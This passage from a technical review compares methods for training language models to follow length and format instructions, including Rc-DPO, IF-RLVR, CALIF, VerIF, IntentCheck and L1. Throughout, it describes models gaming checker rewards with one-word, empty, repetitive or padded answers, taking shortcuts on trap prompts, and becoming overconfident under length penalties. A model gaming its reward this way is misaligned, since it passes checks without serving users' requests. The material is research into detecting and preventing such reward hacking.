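$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)},$$

the Rc-DPO loss for one original pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x_b,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s(x_m,y_l)-s(x,y_l)\big).$$

The joint probability equals $\pi(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, so when two answers share a prompt, $\pi(x)$ cancels and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. The same score $s$ therefore works for both ordinary and Rc-BT pairs.

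But $\pi(x)$ does not cancel when the prompts differ. Training can then lower the loss on a broken-limit pair by making the words of the length instruction less probable, without necessarily changing how the model answers. Met-limit pairs raise the probability of such instructions, so the effects may roughly offset each other. Cai and colleagues do not measure how much of the training goes into predicting prompts.

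An earlier method compares prompts without this complication. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, used two prompts that differ in some constraint and an answer suited to each. Suppose $x_1$ asks for 180 words or less, $x_2$ asks for 180 words or more, $y_1$ has 150 words and $y_2$ has 250. If $a_{ij}$ is the usual DPO score of answer $y_j$ under prompt $x_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(a_{11}+a_{22}-a_{12}-a_{21}\big).$$

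Each answer and each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a fixed preference for short answers cancels, as in Rc-BT. The constants that would otherwise require joint probabilities also cancel. A model could still succeed without using the number, by preferring short answers after "less" and long ones after "more".

IOPO improved on DPO by an average of 2.5% across tests of complex instructions on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The training prompts combined up to 15 constraints of many kinds, so the result is weak evidence about word limits in particular.

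### Answers under upper limits

Rc-DPO avoided the collapse that LIFT-plus suffered under the same limits, which averaged 180 words. The table also includes R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO but does not train the model on length instructions.

| Model | Compliance, Rc-DPO | Average words, Rc-DPO | Win ratio, DPO | Win ratio, R-DPO | Win ratio, Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 82.0% | 177 | 34.0% | 34.5% | 44.1% |
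| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 108 | 32.2% | 31.9% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 94.5% | 119 | 35.4% | 47.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 90 | 43.9% | 43.8% | 64.7% |

The models kept to most or all of the limits and won more comparisons than after ordinary DPO. Full compliance with 802 different limits, at an average of 90 or 108 words, suggests that the two Instruct models adjusted to each prompt. AlpacaEval-LI takes its limits from the length of strong models' answers, so the models may have adjusted partly by recognising requests that need only a short answer. Cai and colleagues did not vary the limit while keeping the request fixed, which would separate the effect of the limit from that of the request.

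Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used only about half of the average limit. Its win ratio was about 64%, the same as without a limit, so the judge's ratings showed no loss relative to the starting model. But the judge's conciseness criterion favours brief answers, and a reader who wanted detail might have preferred longer ones, so the model may have a mild short bias that this evaluation cannot detect.

Results on ordinary requests help to show how much the conciseness criterion matters. Each cell gives average words, then the win ratio.

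| Model | DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 517 / 33.5% | 583 / 40.4% | 208 / 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261 / 28.4% | 235 / 34.2% | 228 / 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 436 / 46.3% | 466 / 49.1% | 202 / 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 248 / 42.5% | 216 / 42.6% | 205 / 64.3% |

In the two Instruct models, R-DPO's answers were on average within about 11 words of Rc-DPO's, but they won 10 and 22 points less often, so brevity cannot explain Rc-DPO's advantage in those models. In the base models, Rc-DPO's answers were less than half as long as R-DPO's, and the criterion could account for some of the difference.

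Under lower limits, Rc-DPO beat R-DPO on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, R-DPO won 47.8% of comparisons against 45.6% for Rc-DPO, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Larger models and related methods

The first versions of the paper covered models of up to 8 billion parameters. A summary of the 2026 conference version by Cai and colleagues lists two larger reward models. Quality accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.6% for Gemma-2-9B-it and from 65.6% to 81.7% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the benefit did not shrink as model size increased over this range.

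The same summary compares Rc-DPO with SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model. On ordinary requests, SimPO won 58.1% of comparisons using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 41.3% using Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It achieved about two thirds of Rc-DPO's gain over ordinary DPO without any length-instructed pairs. A better loss alone may therefore provide much of the improvement in ordinary answers, but it would not teach a model to obey a limit.

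No independent group appears to have repeated the Rc-DPO experiments. The most useful missing experiment would compare Rc-DPO with LIFT's original mixture, including its loose limits, using the same models and judge. LIFT-plus's scores suggest that it was trained only on reversed pairs with tight limits, which would make it a weak baseline.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* independently supports the broader idea of varying the prompt. Its method turns a broken constraint into its opposite and uses each of two answers as the preferred one in turn. If the two answers fall on either side of a word limit, always choosing the shorter one is then right exactly half the time. The method beat DPO by 1.1 to 7.2 points on SysBench, a test of system prompts in long conversations, with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. These scores measure whether answers follow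 constraints, so they do not rule out a loss of quality.

Other researchers have kept the prompt fixed and controlled the answers more tightly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) criticize earlier methods, including Cai and colleagues', for not explicitly separating verbosity from quality. The criticism fits Rc-BT poorly, since Rc-BT uses the same answer on both sides, which is the strictest possible control on content. Kim, Oh and Lee rewrite answers to change either length or content while keeping the other about the same. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, they shorten A to B's length without changing A's meaning. If most of these rewrites reverse the model's choice, they treat the original preference as length bias and train the model to prefer B.

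That correction depends on good rewriting, because a summary that loses a useful detail could also make B look better. Kim and colleagues want to stop length from affecting the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has the same goal and models the relation between length and reward directly. But a reward model that ignores length completely would be no use for enforcing a 180-word limit. Rc-BT addresses a different problem by teaching a model when length should count.

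## Rewards that pay for content as well as compliance

Rc-BT changes preference pairs, so it does not help a developer who trains against a checker, whose reward does not depend on the request. Researchers have tried to address this with a stronger drift penalty, a bonus for likely answers, judge models and explicit content requirements. Most of their experiments use mixtures of constraints rather than word limits alone, but they aim to prevent the same failure.

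### A stronger drift penalty

The simplest fix leaves the reward unchanged and uses a penalty to keep the model closer to its starting point. When Yoon and colleagues tried seven penalty coefficients on Qwen3-1.7B, larger ones preserved answer quality better but improved compliance less. At 0.05, the setting that fully preserved quality, compliance rose by less than one percentage point.

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A model that fails 78% of its prompts has to change its answers to comply, and the penalty lowers the reward for even a well-written, compliant answer if the original model would rarely have produced it.

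A moderate penalty doesn't reliably prevent gaming either. Guo and colleagues found that models trained with the penalty but without their check on the user's intent still took many shortcuts on trap prompts. Adding a penalty of 0.005 to their full method lowered its IFEval score by 1.1 points.

### A bonus for likely answers

IF-RLVR's reward omits the likelihood of an answer given the request alone, so an obvious repair is to add it. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log-likelihood per token of answer $y$, which the frozen copy of the model computes from the request without the constraints. Yoon and colleagues tested the reward

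$$r(y)=R(y)+\alpha\,e^{\ell(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[R(y)>0],$$

where $R(y)$ is the share of constraints that the answer meets, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the last factor is 1 if the answer meets at least one constraint and 0 otherwise.

The typical probability of a token in Qwen3-1.7B's answers did rise, from 22% to 51%. But this was the training run that drifted into long, repetitive answers, so the bonus prevented very short answers by causing over-generation. Quality fell to 1.91, below even the 2.16 that followed ordinary IF-RLVR.

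Repetition raises the average log-probability because a language model assigns high probability to text that already appears in its context. Suppose a 50-token sentence averages −1.5 per token the first time and −0.05 in every later copy. One copy gets a bonus of 0.022, while ten copies average about −0.2 and get a bonus of 0.082.

Such small differences can matter because GRPO rescales them. If all the answers to a prompt get the same checker reward, their total rewards differ only by the bonus. GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a gap of a few hundredths produces advantages as large as a gap between passing and failing would.

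### CALIF

Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), which Yoon and colleagues propose, gives a fixed bonus to answers whose likelihood falls within a range. Before training, the model writes two answers for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The frozen copy scores both given the request alone. The first score is the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the second is the upper bound, $\ell_1$. The reward is then

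$$r(y)=\begin{cases}R(y) & \text{if } \ell(y)<\ell_0\\ R(y)+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[R(y)>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell(y)\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y)>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

An answer below the range gets no bonus because it may serve the request worse than the model's answers did before training. An answer above the range loses the checker reward too, because it is more predictable than the model's natural reply, which suggests repetition. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, no answer to that prompt gets a bonus, and answers above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

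The next table applies this to the vaccine prompt with its 180-word limit, using invented likelihoods and bounds of −1.6 and −0.9. The advantages come from applying the GRPO formula to these four answers as a group.

| Answer | Average log-likelihood | Checker's reward | CALIF reward | Advantage, checker | Advantage, CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immunity" (1 word) | −7.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
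| Good explanation (150 words) | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 | +0.58 | +1.09 |
| Fuller explanation (250 words) | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| One sentence nine times (171 words) | −0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.00 |

CALIF ranks the good explanation first and removes the reward for repetition, but "Immunity" still has a large positive advantage in this group. The bonus has its full effect when every answer passes the checker. In a group containing only "Immunity" and the good explanation, "Immunity" gets an advantage of −1 and the good explanation gets +1. With the checker alone, both would get zero.

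This may explain why the size of the bonus hardly matters. Yoon and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1, and compliance improved at every value while quality stayed near its original level.

Across the five model settings in which IF-RLVR had reduced quality, CALIF largely avoided the loss:

| Average of five settings | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on IFBench | 26.98% | 44.93% | 34.64% |
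| Quality on IFBench (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Answers meeting every criterion on AdvancedIF | 28.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |

CALIF scores about ten points lower on compliance than IF-RLVR and keeps only 43% of its gain. This is a real drawback for a developer whose software rejects any answer in the wrong format, but it matters less to most users because many of IF-RLVR's extra passes are poor answers. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and by 0.28 with CALIF. CALIF's answers also met all the criteria in AdvancedIF, which experts wrote to cover content as well as form, more often than IF-RLVR's did. The AdvancedIF row averages the results for each setting.

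Direct comparisons also favour CALIF. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders. It preferred CALIF's answer in 1,065 pairs and IF-RLVR's in 222, and had no consistent preference in the other 213. On the prompt about a Python function, which IF-RLVR had answered with "config", CALIF's model wrote three sentences that passed the check and scored 7 out of 10.

Both bounds are necessary. The following results are all for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning.

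| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Removing the lower bound made answers even shorter than under the checker alone, and removing the upper bound made them longer and worse. The exact position of the bounds mattered less. When Yoon and colleagues estimated each bound from eight answers instead of one, and made the range slightly narrower or wider, quality was 4.04 and 4.00.

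CALIF's main weakness is that it measures likelihood rather than quality. A 150-word answer full of generalities about vaccines would probably fall within the range and receive the bonus. The lower bound also depends on how well the starting model handles constraints. If that model already writes "No. 0 1 2 3 4" when a prompt requires five numbers, the bound would be very low and similar answers could qualify. CALIF is therefore better suited to preventing a model from learning to neglect the request than to correcting one that already has.

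### Bonuses from judges and reward models

A model that evaluates the answer can catch empty text that likelihood misses. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, whose score decided whether an answer that met its constraints received a bonus or a penalty. Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score does not separate doing the task from obeying the constraints.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a similar method, in which an answer that met at least one constraint earned the bonus if a judge rated it above that judge's average. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

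| Model | Source of the bonus | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| | Starting model as judge | 28.11% | 4.64 |
| | Larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| | Starting model as judge | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| | Larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced the best quality ratings, but training used the same rating instructions as the evaluation, which gives the judge-based rewards an advantage on this measure. CALIF had the highest compliance for both models. It came first on ten of the 11 metrics for Tülu 3 8B and seven for Qwen3-4B, including three benchmarks with detailed criteria among the 11. It also requires less computation, since it needs at most one extra pass of the frozen copy over each answer, while a judge has to generate a rating.

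*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check only the constraints that code cannot, such as style and content. The code and the model each return 1 if the answer meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

There is a good reason to leave counting to code. In a test with pairs of answers, Peng and colleagues looked at cases where the worse answer broke only a length, format or keyword constraint. Code picked the right answer 60.6% of the time, and QwQ-32B only 31.5%. (Pairs that a method could not separate presumably counted as errors.)

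They then trained Tülu 3 SFT with different parts of the reward removed. This earlier version of Tülu 3 had only been trained to imitate example answers. Multi-IF tests how well models follow instructions over several turns of conversation, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints, including constraints on content.

| Checks in the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
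| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Judge only, for style and content | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| Code and judge | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |

With the code-only reward, the model improved on IFEval but fell four points below its starting score on CFBench. Adding the judge raised its CFBench score above the starting score. The comparison puts the code-only reward at a disadvantage, because about 78% of the training constraints needed a judge and so did not count toward it.

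Peng and colleagues say that VerIF preserves general ability, but the evidence on ordinary requests is limited. Tülu 3 SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, far below the 39.9% of the finished Tülu 3, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. The judge is also slow. Even on eight GPUs, computing rewards for one batch took about 180 seconds, around 80% of each training step.

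VerIF's judge checks whether an answer meets the stated constraints, rather than whether it serves the request. If a prompt's only soft constraint is a formal tone, an empty but formal answer can still get a full score.

Guo and colleagues address this with IntentCheck, in which a judge extracts what the user wants and decides whether the answer provides it. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise. This reward cut shortcuts on the trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without IntentCheck, training reached 90.0% on IFEval, but the model often took shortcuts. In another set of runs, models trained with code checks alone took shortcuts on up to 65.7% of the traps.

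The remaining 7.60% shows that an intent judge can still miss shortcuts. The wording of the judge's task also matters. Guo and colleagues break their other judged criteria into a checklist of specific questions. Replacing the checklist with a single question lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by 4.3 points and its average on 12 general benchmarks by 3.2 points.

### Content requirements inside the reward

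AI21's LIFT-Train extends the checklist idea by writing content requirements into the prompt. A typical task asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships with a given outline, and requires one section to be in German, trace the tournament's origins and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check the outline, the keyword and the language, and a judge that sees only the relevant section checks the content.

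The reward is a weighted average,

$$r=0.1\,s+0.9\,b,$$

where $s$ is the share of outline constraints that the document meets and $b$ is the share of all other constraints. Goldstein and colleagues say that a document with perfect formatting and no meaningful text would earn almost nothing. That is true only if the formatting is just the outline, because the 90% share also includes keywords, emoji counts and letter case. Suppose half of the constraints in that share concern content. A document that met everything else and none of those would earn $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. The missing content would still cost it 0.45, so the model has a strong incentive to supply it.

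Answers stayed long throughout training. No answer of fewer than 30 words scored 0.8 or more, whereas many did in the IFTrain run.

The gains outside LIFT-Bench were small. After 180 steps, Qwen2.5-7B had gained 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench, which uses the same scoring as the training reward. It gained 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench, two outside tests that also judge content, and both of which had fallen slightly under IFTrain. On IFBench it gained only 0.8 points, a small fraction of IFTrain's gain. LIFT-Train therefore avoided the collapse but taught the model little about other kinds of constraints.

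The two training sets also have different prompts, so the effect of the reward is harder to isolate. LIFT-Train contains requests for documents on encyclopedia topics, while IFTrain uses requests from real conversations. Goldstein and colleagues partly control for this with a version of LIFT-Train that has no outlines and resembles IFTrain in form. Its answers did not degrade either, which supports the view that the content requirements explain the difference, but the topics still differed. None of the released LIFT-Train constraints is a word limit, so the experiment does not show what effect a content reward would have under a limit such as "180 words or less".

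### Adding the two terms or multiplying them

VerIF averages its two scores, while IFDecorator, which includes IntentCheck, requires both. For scores from 0 to 1, this amounts to multiplying them. The difference matters most when a constraint is hard to meet.

Suppose an empty answer always complies and has a quality of 0.1, while a good answer has a quality of 0.8 but only sometimes complies. The table gives the average reward for each kind of answer.

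| How often the good answer complies | Average of the scores: good answer | Average of the scores: empty answer | Product of the scores: good answer | Product of the scores: empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 22% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With the average, the empty answer earns more than the good answer whenever the good answer complies less than 30% of the time. The product lowers that threshold to 12.5%. Either form would work for a generous word limit, which is easy to meet. But Qwen3-1.7B met only 22% of IFBench's constraints before training, and at that rate empty answers would earn more than good ones with the average, though not with the product.

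Giving quality more weight in the average creates the opposite problem. With 90% of the weight on quality, a compliant explanation with a quality of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.82, while one that breaks the limit but has a quality of 0.9 gets 0.81. This difference gives the model almost no incentive to obey the limit. Multiplying quality by compliance instead gives the second explanation a reward of 0.

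If no answer in a group passes every check, the product is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore generate training prompts with pass rates in a chosen range, making easy prompts harder and replacing impossible ones. Leaving the hardest prompts in lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points.

Work on reasoning models offers a case in which one team used both forms. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to solve mathematics problems within a stated number of tokens, including its written reasoning. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a target of $N$, the reward for an exact target is additive:

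$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|N-n|.$$

For an upper limit, it is multiplicative:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\times\text{clip}\big(0.0003\,(N-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With $N$ at 2,000 tokens, the two rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Additive, exact target | Multiplicative, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 |
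| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.45 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Under the additive reward, lengthening a wrong answer from 500 tokens to 2,000 raises its reward by 0.45, even if the extra text is padding. The multiplicative reward is zero for a wrong answer of any length. Brevity increases it only when the answer is correct, so the model cannot get a higher reward by giving up early.

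The exact-target model missed its length targets by about 3% on average in mathematics, and its accuracy was about one percentage point below that of a comparable model trained without length targets. The upper-limit model matched the comparable model's accuracy, and often needed as little as half the tokens of the exact-target model. With answers averaging about 750 tokens, it solved 46.2% of problems on four mathematics tests, against 41.2% for the exact-target model. These results don't isolate the effect of the two formulas, because Aggarwal and Welleck trained the upper-limit model by continuing from the exact-target one, and the two had different goals. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards in the same order, for about 300 steps and then 100.

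A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the first factor in the product is reliable. For an explanation of vaccines, a judge has to supply that factor. If the judge wrongly rejects a good answer, multiplying the factors removes the whole reward, while averaging them removes only part of it.

### When one correction creates another bias

The direct likelihood bonus replaced very short answers with repetition. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this kind of outcome, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then exploits another that is correlated with it. In their main experiment, a penalty on every token made a small Llama model's answers shorter, less accurate and more confident. The prompts had no length instructions, so the experiment tests a correction for ordinary length bias.

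Lamparth and colleagues trained the model with a reward equal to a reward model's score minus $\lambda n/100$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. They trained it four times at each of three values of $\lambda$, then asked it general-knowledge questions and how likely its answers were to be right.

| $\lambda$ | Average answer length in tokens | Correct answers on TriviaQA | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
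|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The model did not clearly become more or less likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that reward models score confident wording higher and that a length penalty encourages the model to drop its hedges. They did not test this explanation directly. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 52% at the strongest penalty. The result comes from one model and one reward model.

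Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. They construct four starting models and one corrected reward, whose scores on the fixed set are the same in all four cases. Training with that reward improves the first model without side effects, improves the second with a side effect, moves the third's bias elsewhere and only harms the fourth. The outcome depends on which answers each model tends to write, which a fixed set doesn't show. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough reported evidence to exclude substitution. They recommend testing the trained model's own answers, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) even when the correction targets only one of them.

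By that standard, CALIF has better evidence than most repairs. Yoon and colleagues tested the trained models' own answers and measured the answers' length and, for one model, how much they repeated themselves. ComplexBench's Utility score, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy, stayed within one point of its starting value in all five settings, so there is no sign of the accuracy loss that the token penalty caused. Yoon and colleagues did not measure stated confidence.
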